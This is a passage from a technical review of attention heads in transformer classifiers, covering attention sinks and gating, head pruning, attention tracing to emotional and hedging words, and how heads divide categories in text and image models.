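If heads need sinks because they can't switch themselves off, giving them a way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by multiplying the head's output by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the receiving token. In a generative model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model also predicted text better.

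Two variants support the explanation. The first token still got 30% of the attention when all heads shared the same gates, and 45% when the gates couldn't go below 0.5. So the ability to shut down each head separately removes the sink. Another variant, which gated the value vectors, cut the largest numbers in the model's internal vectors from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still got 30% of the attention. Very large internal values may help create the sink in Llama-2, but sinks can form without them.

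Another remedy is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights can sum to less than 1. Su and colleagues cite a result in which this reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Some recent models have remedies built in. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next uses gates, while GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned bias that absorbs the surplus attention.

Gates make attention maps cleaner, but the maps don't show how much of a head's output the gate lets through. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was only 0.12, so a head can have a striking map while its gate blocks nearly all of its output.

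In models that still have sinks, excluding the first token doesn't always remove all of them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes other sinks that arise in the middle layers, based on experiments with 11 model families. In the translation model of *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the sinks are language tags and punctuation, so researchers can filter them out by token type.

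Fixed thresholds cause the same problem when identifying attention sinks as when identifying specialised heads. One criterion in Su and colleagues' survey counts a token as a sink only if it receives 1,000 times the average attention, which is impossible in a short review.

### What fine-tuning changes

Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. They also looked for heads in which many tokens attend to the same kind of word, such as nouns, verbs or negations. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects on three of the tasks, and to negations on QNLI, but their attention to these words was negligible compared with their attention to [CLS] and [SEP].

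Pande and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed attention most in the final layers, where attention to [SEP] fell and attention to tokens in the same sentence rose. Attention to [CLS] barely changed. [SEP] can lose attention during fine-tuning and still receive more than any other token, so a preference the classifier learned from its labels may be a small change in an attention map dominated by patterns from pretraining.

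### Which heads can a model do without?

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making their attention weights equal, so that a head still passed on information but no longer selected it. On every task, disabling the right head improved results, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, the task of judging whether one text follows from another.

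The 3.2-point gain on RTE is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to about nine of the 277 validation examples, and Kovaleva and colleagues found the best layer by trying all 12 on those same examples. The results are better evidence that many heads are redundant than that they hurt performance. The method also can't test heads with very broad attention, because making their weights equal hardly changes them.

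Even a head with a recognisable linguistic role may be dispensable. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in BERT that linked words to their roles in a situation, such as "agitated" to the person who is agitated. Disabling either one didn't reduce accuracy on any of the tasks.

In machine translation, heads with recognisable roles mattered more. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 heads that process the source sentence in an English–Russian model. They gave each head an adjustable gate, added a penalty for every open gate and continued training, which closed the gates on the least useful heads. Unlike Qiu and colleagues' gates, these didn't depend on the text.

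On a standard translation dataset, ten heads were enough to score within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, four were enough to score within 0.25 points. When 17 heads remained, they still covered all the roles Voita and colleagues identified, which were attending to neighbouring words, to grammatically related words and to rare words. With even fewer heads, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began attending to grammatically related ones, so the roles remained even as heads became less specialised.

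Attention to neighbours is therefore more than noise, even though it reveals little about the task. So is attention to rare words, which came from a single head in the first layer. In the model trained on subtitles, when a sentence contained a word outside the 500 most common, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest word 66% of the time. In a news classifier, a similar head would often pick out "midfielder" or "dividend" and could easily be mistaken for a topic detector. You could distinguish the two by checking whether the head also picks out rare words unrelated to any category.

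### Similar maps, different outputs

An attention map doesn't show what a head passes on, so Halevi and colleagues also compared the outputs of heads in BERT before fine-tuning. They took the dot product of a head's output vectors for every pair of tokens in a text. A high dot product means the two vectors point in similar directions, are long, or both.

In the last layer, nearly all heads attended to the same sentence separators, but they differed in which tokens had similar outputs. One head gave high similarity scores to repeated words anywhere in the text, while the others mostly gave them to pairs of nearby tokens. Within each text, a head's high-scoring pairs tended to share one token, which usually differed from head to head. Halevi and colleagues interpret this as specialisation. But a token with an unusually long output vector would score highly with many others, so the result could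 partly reflect vector length rather than any relationship between the words.

*Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* (Jo and Myaeng, 2020) tested more directly what the heads' outputs contain. For each head in seven models, Jo and Myaeng trained simple classifiers to predict ten properties of a sentence, such as its length or whether its subject is plural, from the head's output for a single token ([CLS] in BERT). In BERT, heads in the lower layers were best for predicting sentence length, and those in the upper layers were best for detecting swapped words.

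Jo and Myaeng then joined the outputs of the 12 best heads in BERT-base into a vector the same size as the last layer's [CLS] vector. Accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained rose from 25% with the [CLS] vector to 73% with the joined vector. Accuracy at telling whether the subject was plural rose from 82% to 88%. The outputs of some heads thus contain information that is hard to recover from the final [CLS] vector. However, a classifier trained on a head's output can find information that the model never uses.

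## Do heads in a trained classifier pick out the words that carry meaning?

Many heads do, but less selectively than published heat maps suggest. In classifiers with a single attention layer, the words that point to one category usually receive the most attention. In transformers, some heads give emotional words or expressions of doubt a much larger share of attention than would be expected by chance. But a classifier can be just as accurate without this preference.

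The answer also depends on what counts as meaning. Researchers have compared attention with emotion ratings, words that people marked as evidence, and words that occur mainly in one category. These measures can disagree. For example, "Thursday" may be good evidence that an article is a news report but have little to do with its subject.

### Classifiers built to be read

Yang and colleagues' network had one learned query for words. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, gave a recurrent classifier 30, so that each text had 30 sets of attention weights, and different sets could pick out different parts of it. To stop them from settling on the same words, Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

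P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

A is a table with one row per set of weights and one column per word. Multiplying it by its transpose gives the product of every row with itself and with every other row. A row's product with itself is 1 if all its weight is on one word, and smaller the more the weight spreads. The product of two different rows is 0 if they put weight on no words in common. The penalty subtracts 1 from each row's product with itself (I is the identity matrix), then squares all the entries and adds them up. The following example calculates the penalty for two sets of weights over "not a good film".

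| First set | Second set | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All on "not" | All on "good" | 0 |
| Spread evenly | Spread evenly | 1.25 |
| All on "good" | All on "good" | 2 |

The penalty therefore favours sets that each concentrate on a few words of their own. It can't reach 0 in a text with fewer than 30 tokens, because there are too few tokens for each set to have its own.

One of the classifiers predicted Twitter users' age groups. Lin and colleagues compared versions with and without the penalty on a randomly chosen tweet. Without the penalty, the sets of weights largely overlapped and together put a lot of weight on "it". With the penalty, they focused on "mail-replies spam", which is at least a plausible clue to someone's age.

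Another classifier predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews. In short reviews, the attention covered most of the phrases that explained the rating. In one long five-star review, "so much fun" got much of the attention, while "highly recommend" and "amazing food" got little. This evidence comes from ten one-star or five-star reviews, all of which the classifier had rated with more than 80% confidence. The heat maps add up all 30 sets of attention weights, so they don't show whether different sets picked out different meanings.

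The penalty raised accuracy from 61.7% to 64.2% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 80.5% on the tweets. With 2,000 test reviews, each Yelp figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty barely changed accuracy.

Liu, Greene and Dong (2022), in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, extended the idea by treating each head of a news classifier as a topic. Each head weights the words of an article and adds up their weighted vectors. A second attention layer then weights the heads, and the model predicts the category from the weighted sum of their outputs. The model had 180 heads for long articles in 15 categories and 30 heads for headlines with short descriptions in 26 categories.

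In the basic version, a word has the same vector in every text, so a head gives it the same score in every text. Liu and colleagues could therefore list each head's 25 highest-scoring words from the whole vocabulary without averaging over articles. They labelled some of the lists by hand and measured coherence, which reflects how strongly the words in a list are associated with each other in use.

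| Label | Some of the top 25 words | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | voter, impeachment, electorate, judicial | 0.76 |
| Household | towels, linen, bowls, slippers | 0.73 |
| Unknown | serveware, depositors, horseshoes, mailboxes | 0.61 |
| Diseases | measles, listeria, stepfamilies, bestival | 0.45 |
| Schedule | evening, annual, month, weekend | 0.38 |

The average coherence was 0.58 for the long articles and 0.56 for the short ones. The score is only a rough guide, since the "Unknown" list scores higher than "Schedule", which most readers would find easier to name. The labels are also generous, as the "Diseases" head favours stepfamilies and Bestival, a music festival, too. Liu and colleagues give 16 lists and could not label four of them. They picked examples with a wide range of coherence scores, so the proportion without a label may be different among all the heads.

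They also penalized heads for spreading attention widely, to make them more selective. On the long articles, a mild penalty narrowed a head's attention from the equivalent of about 24 equally weighted words to about 9, and accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.0%. A penalty ten times as strong left the equivalent of one word per head, and accuracy dropped to 72.9%.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed word vectors with vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.8% on the long articles and from 69.7% to 75.7% on the short ones. But the topics became harder to recognise, because each vector now also contained information about the surrounding words.

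### Tracing attention back to emotional words

In a transformer with several layers, attention in the upper layers goes to vectors that already mix information from many words. Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, therefore trace attention back to the input with a three-step method they call layer-wise attention tracing. Their models have six layers of eight heads each, followed by an attention layer that combines the token vectors into one.

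1. Start with one unit of attention at the top and divide it among the token positions according to the weights of the final attention layer. Each head gets a copy of the result.
2. Go down one layer at a time. At each layer, every position divides its attention among the tokens it attended to.
3. At the bottom, add up what each token has received over all eight heads.

In symbols, the second step is

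Aₗ(i) = Σⱼ αⱼᵢ Aₗ₊₁(j)

where Aₗ₊₁(j) is the attention that has reached position j from above, and αⱼᵢ is the weight that the head in layer l gives token i when gathering information for token j.

For example, suppose a model has two attention layers with one head each. The final layer puts 0.7 of its attention on the position of "good" and 0.3 on that of "not". In the layer below, "good" puts 0.6 of its attention on "not" and 0.4 on itself, while "not" attends only to itself. Tracing attention through both layers gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 for "not" and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for "good". Most of the traced attention therefore falls on "not", even though the final layer attends mostly to the position of "good".

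The method deliberately ignores the feed-forward layers and the residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the heads. Ignoring them can change the result. If half of the vector at "good" came through the residual connection, "not" would get 0.51 and "good" 0.49, so "not" would no longer have a clear lead.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to two models. One sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 47.5% accuracy. The other predicted how positive or negative a speaker felt during every five seconds of a story about an emotional event in their life. This second task has no categories, but the same words should matter in both tasks. The second model's predictions matched the annotators' ratings slightly better than the average person's did (0.54 compared with 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement).

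The words with the highest average attention included "sorry", "painful" and "unsatisfying" in the film reviews, and "congratulations", "freaking" and "comfortable" in the life stories. To test this pattern over the whole vocabulary, Wu and colleagues used a lexicon of nearly 14,000 words that volunteers had rated from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). If attention follows emotion in both directions, it should be high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. They fitted the curve

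attention = b₀ + b₁ × valence + b₂ × valence²

where valence is the lexicon rating, and a positive b₂ means a U shape. They found b₂ = 0.283 for the film reviews and 0.242 for the life stories, both highly significant (p < 0.001).

The U shape is clear but weak. The reported t-values imply that the curvature explains only about 2% of the variation in attention between words in the film reviews (t = 7.0, 2,335 words) and about 6% in the life stories (t = 6.2, 660 words). Text length may also contribute to the U shape. Each text's attention scores add up to 1, so a word in a short text gets more attention on average, and an emotional outburst such as "Congratulations!" may well be short.

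Gradient scores, an alternative measure based on how much a small change in a word's vector would affect the output, showed no significant U shape (p = 0.19 and 0.28). This doesn't show that they explain the model's decisions any worse, because the lexicon records how people feel about a word in isolation, whether or not the model used it. Judging by the lexicon would also undervalue attention to "not" in "not a good film".

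Wu and colleagues found that each head gave strongly emotional words more attention than expected by chance. In the life-story model, head 4 gave 24% of its traced attention to very negative words, while the other heads averaged about 15%.

Head 4 therefore favors negative words, but about three quarters of its attention goes elsewhere, and most of the attention to negative words is common to all the heads. "Head 4" is also a chain of six heads, because the tracing follows head 4 of the top layer down to head 4 of the layer below, and so on. Matching heads by number is arbitrary, since each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on. The result comes from one trained model, as Wu and colleagues point out, so another training run might produce a different pattern.

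### Do heads find the words that people mark?

People can also mark the words that justify a label, which gives a more direct test than a lexicon. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify sentences, using only labels for whole sentences. One classifier detected uncertainty in scientific and other texts, and two detected grammatical errors in English essays. Bujel and colleagues then checked whether any head attended to the words that annotators had marked as hedges or errors.

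They scored each word by the average attention it received from all tokens, chose the head that did best on a development set, and tested it on other sentences. Their main measure, mean average precision, is 100 if all the marked words score higher than all the others.

| Method | Hedges | Essay errors (FCE) | Essay errors (BEA 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14 | 34 | 27 |
| LIME | 78 | 38 | 31 |
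| Best single head | 80 | 48 | 41 |

LIME, a separate explanation method, estimates each word's effect on the prediction by hiding words at random, here in 5,000 versions of each sentence. The best head matched or beat LIME on all three tasks. In one sentence about a type of immune cell, the head gave 0.37 to "seems", 0.17 to "may", and no more than 0.03 to any other word in the excerpt.

Hedges are probably easier to pick out than grammatical errors because a few words, such as "may", account for many hedges. Whether a word is an error depends much more on the words around it.

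The head was much worse at deciding whether a given word was a hedge, which requires a cut-off. With the cut-off that worked best on the development set, the head's F1 score on hedges was 26 out of 100, compared with 57 for LIME. (F1 combines the share of marked words a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct.) On the two essay datasets, the head scored 24 and 20, hardly better than the 23 and 17 for random scores. One likely reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so a hedge gets less attention if the sentence is long or contains a second hedge, and a cut-off that works for one sentence can fail for another.

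The researchers also needed the annotators' marks to find the right head. The result shows that a sentence classifier can contain a head that tracks hedges, but it doesn't show that someone could identify that head without such marks. The head may have already tracked hedges before fine-tuning.

### Words that reveal the genre

The words that help predict a category often have little to do with a text's subject. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) studied CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, after fine-tuning it to tell news from opinion. In 1,000 test articles, the important tokens in news were signs of reported speech and references to time. In opinion pieces, they were expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns.

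Escouflaire and colleagues got these results from layer-wise relevance propagation, not raw attention weights, although they call their heat maps attention maps. The method takes the score for the predicted category and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer without changing the total, until every token has a share. These shares reflect the whole model, so they can't show which head, if any, picks out quotations or pronouns.

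*Mieux comprendre pour mieux classer*, a poster from the same group (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues), lists the top words for each genre. CamemBERT seems to recognise news largely by the way journalists report it. Its top words for news include the French words for "Thursday", "stresses" and "according to", along with AFP, the name of a news agency. Its top words for opinion include "imagine", "true", "humour" and "in short". A simpler model based on linguistic rules relied more on words for events, with "killed", "injured" and "arrested" among its top words for news.

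Readers and models also mark text differently. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to classify short French newspaper excerpts and highlight the words that led to their decision. They then fine-tuned 100 copies of CamemBERT that differed only in the random seed, and compared the two groups on ten excerpts. The readers highlighted a few long passages, while the models' relevance was spread over many separate tokens.

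The readers agreed with each other more about the most important words, while the models agreed more when all tokens were included. The readers were more consistent on opinion pieces and the models on news. The ten excerpts were relatively clear cases, because Bogaert and colleagues chose them from the 16 (out of 60) that all 26 people in the first round had put in the same category.

The 100 copies classified texts equally well, but their explanations of the same prediction could differ. A list of important words from a single classifier may therefore partly reflect its random seed.

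### Why training moves attention to predictive words

Nothing in the usual training objective rewards attention to meaningful words, since it measures only errors in the predicted category. Sun and Lu explain the preference by working out how training changes their one-layer classifier. As in the first section, the text's score s is the sum of the words' polarity scores sⱼ, each multiplied by its attention weight αⱼ. If the attention score of word j rises slightly, s changes at the rate

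αⱼ (sⱼ − s)

More attention to a word pulls the text's score towards that word's polarity. Suppose the head in "not a good film" were the whole classifier, with the values along "positive" as polarity scores. The text's score would be −0.29. The rate at which this score changes as a word's attention score rises is 0.23 × (−4 + 0.29), or about −0.85, for "not" and 0.62 × (1 + 0.29), or about +0.80, for "good". Since the review is negative, training lowers the text's score by raising the attention score of "not" and lowering that of "good".

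Over the training set, these changes add up for some words and cancel out for others. A word such as "dreadful" occurs almost only in negative reviews, so its polarity score becomes strongly negative and nearly every review that contains it raises its attention score. A word such as "film" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews and has a polarity score close to zero, so the changes to its attention score mostly cancel out. The process also reinforces itself, because the more attention a word receives in a text, the more that text changes the word's polarity score.

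Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, propose that attention comes to pick out meaningful words in two stages. Early in training, attention is nearly uniform, and the model learns which words go with which label from how often they occur together. Attention then shifts to the words the model has already linked to a label.

To test the first stage, the researchers trained recurrent classifiers with the attention weights fixed at equal values. For each position in a text, they calculated the probability that such a model would give the correct label if it attended only to that position. They then checked whether the position a normally trained model attended to most ranked in the top 5% by this probability.

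| Texts | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 65% | 5% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 53% | 5% |
| News stories (AG News) | 39% | 6% |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 20% | 8% |

A model that has never learned to direct its attention can therefore partly predict where a normal model will attend.

The reverse order doesn't seem to work. Snell and colleagues trained models to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in different orders. Every input word occurred with every output word equally often, so there was nothing to learn in the first stage. Some of the 20 training runs failed, although copying is a simple task. When the sequences contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, every run succeeded.

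Extra heads also helped with the difficult version. A single head is enough to perform the task, but a model with eight was likely to learn it if just one of them had favourable starting weights. This could be one reason researchers can remove so many heads from a trained model, since some may have been useful mainly as extra chances of getting favourable starting weights.

Snell and colleagues point out a weakness in their own account, which assumes that information about a word stays at that word's position. They trained a recurrent network to detect one keyword in sequences of 40 words, again with equal attention weights. At first, the evidence was strongest at the keyword's position. After long training, it was strongest at the last position and no stronger than average at the keyword's. A model that attended to the last word would then be using the keyword, even though its attention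 map would highlight the last word.

Both explanations concern a single attention layer trained from scratch. BERT's heads already have strong attention patterns before fine-tuning, and each one takes in vectors that earlier layers have mixed across words. Fine-tuning probably pushes them towards predictive words too, but these experiments don't test that.

### Accurate classifiers that don't single out these words

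Even in the simple classifier, the preference depends on the settings. When Sun and Lu set the scaling factor to 100 instead of 10 on film-review sentences, positive words got lower attention scores than neutral ones. Accuracy hardly changed, at 81.2% compared with 82.2%. With such a large factor, the attention weights are nearly equal, so the model in effect averages the words' polarity scores, which still distinguish positive words from negative ones well enough to classify the sentences.

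Adding a constraint during training restored the expected pattern, with both positive and negative words generally getting more attention than neutral ones. The constraint didn't noticeably improve accuracy, so ordinary training does little to encourage readable attention at such settings.

Bujel and colleagues saw something similar in a transformer. They added an attention layer on top of RoBERTa that scored each word between 0 and 1, then divided each score by the total to get the word's weight. In the sentence about immune cells, every word in the excerpt scored 0.99. Across the hedging task, mean average precision was 20, not much above the 14 for random scores. The classifier still recognised uncertain sentences about as well as plain RoBERTa, with an F1 score of 86.3 compared with 86.7. The layers below had already spread the relevant information across the sentence, so it was available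 to the extra layer at almost any word.

Squaring the scores before dividing by the total changed this. If two words score 0.9 and 0.3, squaring raises the first word's share from 75% to 90%, so attention is concentrated on fewer words. Mean average precision on hedges rose from 20 to 91, while the F1 score for whole sentences rose only from 86.3 to 87.2.

A word can also get most of the attention just because the other words score lower. In the three-word text "is this progress", Sun and Lu's classifier gave most of its attention to "progress", which it treated as neutral. All three words had negative attention scores, but the weights must add up to 1, and "progress" had the least negative score.

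## Does the same head serve several categories?

The same head usually serves several categories. In a six-layer BERT that sorts sentences into 64 categories, a head in the last layer recognises about 21 of them on average, and about four heads in that layer recognise the average category. These figures depend on what counts as recognising a category. A more lenient count for the same task gives about 62 categories per head.

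In a classifier with only two categories, such as "positive" and "negative", evidence for one is also evidence against the other, so every useful head serves both. The classifiers tested below all have at least ten categories.

### Silencing all heads but one

In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) use a measure they call single-head performance. It works as follows for a classifier with 12 heads per layer and 64 categories.

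1. Freeze the fine-tuned model up to and including the attention step of the layer that contains the head.
2. Take the 768 numbers that the layer's heads produce, 64 per head, before W_O mixes them. Connect them to a new output layer, the readout, which has one output per category, and train only the readout.
3. Silence every head except one, so that only its 64 numbers reach the readout.
4. Run labelled texts through the model. For every pair of categories i and j, calculate the average score that texts of category i receive for category j. This gives a table of 64 rows and 64 columns.
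5. Divide the whole table by its largest entry and choose a threshold. Tzach and colleagues use 0.6.
6. Count the entries above the threshold on the diagonal, where the text's category and the scored category are the same. This is the number of categories the head recognises.

The following invented table shows the result of step 5 for one head in a news classifier with four categories.

| Articles about | Score for sport | Score for business | Score for politics | Score for science |
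|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Business | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Science | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the head recognises sport and business. It also makes one error, because politics articles score 0.70 for business. Tzach and colleagues call such entries noise. With a threshold of 0.3, the head recognises all four categories, although politics articles still score higher for business than for politics. Tzach and colleagues call business and politics a cluster at this threshold, meaning a group of categories that the head responds to but doesn't separate.

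Because every entry is divided by the largest, a head's result for one category depends on its scores for others. If only the score for sport on sport articles doubled, the business entry would fall from 0.65 to about 0.33. At a threshold of 0.6, the head would no longer count as recognising business, even though its response to business articles had not changed.

None of the six steps uses the attention map, so single-head performance measures what information a head's output contains, not where the head attends. Because the readout is new, the test also doesn't show how the original model uses that information.

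### Twelve heads and 64 relation types

Tzach and colleagues applied the method to FewRel, a dataset of sentences sorted by the relation they express between two things, such as a building and its architect. The classifier was right about 66% of the time. In the last layer, each of the 12 heads recognised between 7 and 33 of the 64 relation types, with an average of 20.7. That is an average of about 3.9 heads per type (12 × 20.7 / 64). If only one head had recognised each type, the heads would have averaged 5.3 types each.

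Heads that recognised few relation types were not always precise. Two that recognised only 11 and 12 types had the most wrong entries above the threshold, with 22 and 16 respectively, while another head recognised 25 types and had none. The best candidate for a specialist is the head that recognised seven types, which had one wrong entry.

| Layer | Relation types per head | Heads per relation type | Accuracy with all heads |
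|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 55% |
| 3 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 63% |
| 6 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 64% |

Heads in the later layers thus serve more relation types, but the number of types per head rises much faster than accuracy. In layer 2, the average head recognised fewer than seven types, yet the readout using all the heads already classified 55% of sentences correctly. Scores below the threshold still help when the readout adds them up.

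Tzach and colleagues also found that the classifier was more accurate on relation types that more heads recognised. The extra heads may improve accuracy, but some relations may be easier, which would raise both the accuracy and the number of heads. According to their description, they trained the readout on the validation set and used the same set to fill in the tables, which could make the heads look better than they are.

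A single clue, such as the mention of a place, could help a head recognise many relation types, so a head that recognises 20 of them isn't necessarily polysemantic (carrying out several unrelated behaviours).

### Why another count gives 62

*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, from the same group, uses the same task and a similar silencing method, but counts a category as recognised if the readout predicts it correctly for at least one text. With 64 numbers left on, the size of one head, the readout recognised about 62 of the 64 relation types.

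| What reaches the readout | Average score above 0.6 | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 64 numbers | 20.7 | 62 |

The two columns come from separately trained models, and the 1.5 comes from the end of the layer instead of its attention step. Still, differences this large must be mainly due to the definitions.

"Correct at least once" is a very lenient standard. FewRel has 70 test sentences for each relation type, so a program that guessed evenly among the 64 types would get a given type right at least once with probability 1 − (63/64)⁷⁰, or about 67%, and would "recognise" about 43 types. An untrained network does worse because its guesses aren't even. In the group's comparison, it predicted only about two types, however many numbers reached the readout. The count of 62 therefore reflects training, but it is weak evidence of how reliably one head's worth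 of output identifies each type.

With a single number, the readout was often wrong even on the types it recognised. It was right about 36% of the time on those 4.5 types and never on the others, so its accuracy over all 64 types was about 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

It would also be wrong to conclude that each number specialises in four or five relation types just because the readout recognises so few. If the only input is a number x, category j gets the score

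wⱼx + bⱼ

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the readout's weight and bias for that category. Plotted against x, each category's score is a straight line, and a category can win only if its line is the highest at some value of x. With 64 lines, most are never the highest. The researchers calculated this limit and found that single numbers came very close to it. The limit was similar for an untrained BERT, so the small count is largely a matter of geometry. With two or four numbers, the limit rose faster than the count of recognised types.

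### Is a head a natural unit?

The same paper applies the test to BERT's original training task, predicting hidden tokens. Here each token is a category, and the validation texts contained 28,273 different tokens. On average, a head in the last layer predicted 3,507 of them correctly at least once. But 64 numbers drawn at random from all 12 heads did about as well as 64 from the same head.

This is a problem for treating the head as the unit that specialises. If random sets of numbers recognise as many tokens as real heads do, the count is no evidence that the boundaries between heads matter. However, the comparison covers only how many tokens each set recognises. Real heads could still differ from each other more than random sets do in which tokens they recognise, for example if one recognised mostly names and another mostly verbs.

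Combining heads also lets the readout predict tokens that it can't predict from any single head. It correctly predicted 13,243 tokens from at least one head alone and 23,188 with all 12 heads switched on, so nearly 10,000 tokens required several heads' contributions added together. Accuracy per token rose from 4% with one head to 21% with four and 37% with all 12, in each case averaged over the tokens the readout got right at least once.

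A list of categories for each head can therefore miss much of what the layer can do. A conclusion such as "no head recognises politics" needs care, partly because the classifier may still recognise politics well from scores that are too weak in any one head to pass the test.

### Image classifiers with a leading head

Heads in image classifiers seem to divide the categories more clearly. Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, studied a seven-layer transformer with four heads per layer that sorts small photographs into 100 categories with about 81% accuracy.

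To find out whether each category has a leading head, the researchers tested each of the 64 numbers in a head's output separately, with a threshold of 0.3, to see which categories it detected. They then counted how many of each head's numbers detected each category. A head leads in a category if its count is at least twice that of any other head.

In the last layer, 74 of the 100 categories had a leading head, and the four heads led in 23, 15, 15 and 21 of them. The total stayed at around 70 when the required ratio varied between 1.5 and 2.5. One layer earlier, only 39 categories had a leading head, and one head led in 26 of those.

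Related categories also tended to have the same leading head. The dataset arranges its 100 categories into 20 groups of five, and the first head's 23 categories included every member of two groups. In simulations, 25 categories drawn at random included an average of only 0.015 complete groups. This is better evidence of specialisation than the count of 74, because the criterion for a leading head does not favour related categories.

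The number of categories also affects whether a category has a leading head. A similar classifier for 102 kinds of flower had a leading head for 68 of them, but with only ten categories, no head dominated any of them. Koresh and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for four heads, because each head could handle many more than three categories.

Other heads may also respond to a category that has a leading head. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) measured single-head performance in the same type of classifier, also with a threshold of 0.3. Each of the four heads in the last layer recognised about 37 categories, and their lists partly overlapped. The researchers then trained versions with more heads in the last layer, dividing the same 256 numbers among them.

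| Heads in last layer | Categories per head | Heads per category | Wrong entries above threshold, per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 2.9 | 55.3 |
| 32 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 139.3 |

The number of categories a head serves depends partly on how many heads the designer chose. All four versions were about 81% accurate, so the classifier can work equally well when the categories are divided among its heads in quite different ways.

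The figures for images and text aren't directly comparable because the thresholds differ. At a threshold of 0.6, a head in Tzach and colleagues' BERT recognised about a third of the relation types, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 could only increase that share. Heads also don't always become more selective in later layers. In the image classifier, the number of categories per head fell from 72.5 in layer 4 to 37.5 in layer 7, but in BERT it rose towards the end.

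It's also unclear whether accuracy is higher when a category is concentrated in one head or spread over several. Koresh and colleagues found that categories with a leading head had an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 78% for the rest, which might suggest that concentration helps. Tzach and colleagues' results might suggest that spreading helps. Both could be true, since a category can have a leading head and also appear in several others. Neither study changed how the heads shared the categories while keeping everything else the same, so neither shows that one arrangement causes higher accuracy.

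### How training divides the work

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The signal combines several features, whose strengths vary from input to input. The heads have to find the vector with the signal, and the model outputs the average of what they return.

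In the first phase of training, all the heads learn what the signals have in common, so they are nearly identical. In the second phase, they diverge and learn the varying features one after another, starting with the strongest.

Even after this second phase, heads still share features. Suppose there are two features, each of which can be positive or negative. Each of four heads with ordinary softmax attention ends up with a different combination of signs, so every head responds to both features.

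The softmax contributes to this result because, as with attention sinks, a head that finds nothing relevant can't switch itself off. Sagitova and colleagues compare the softmax with a variant called Bayes-softmax, in which all heads share one total:

αₕⱼ = exp(sₕⱼ + bₕ) / [(1/H) Σₖ Σₗ exp(sₖₗ + bₖ)]

Here sₕⱼ is head h's score for token j, bₕ is a learned bias, H is the number of heads, and the sums run over all heads and all tokens. A head with low scores gets a small share of the total and contributes almost nothing.

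For example, suppose there are two heads and four tokens, with both biases set to 0. The first head gives the relevant token a score of 5 and the others 0. No token matches the second head, so it gives them all 0. With ordinary softmax, the relevant token gets 98% of the first head's attention and 25% of the second's, an average of about 62%. With Bayes-softmax, it gets 96% of the combined attention, and the second head contributes less than 3% of that total.

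Heads with Bayes-softmax tended to learn single features. In a task based on images of handwritten digits, too, ten heads with ordinary softmax each blended several digits, while ten with Bayes-softmax learned clearly distinct ones. A shared head can thus result from the attention formula and needn't mean that the categories are similar. It is uncertain whether this explains the sharing in BERT, because the mathematical model has a single layer and no learned value matrix, so its heads have fewer ways to suppress useless output than BERT's.

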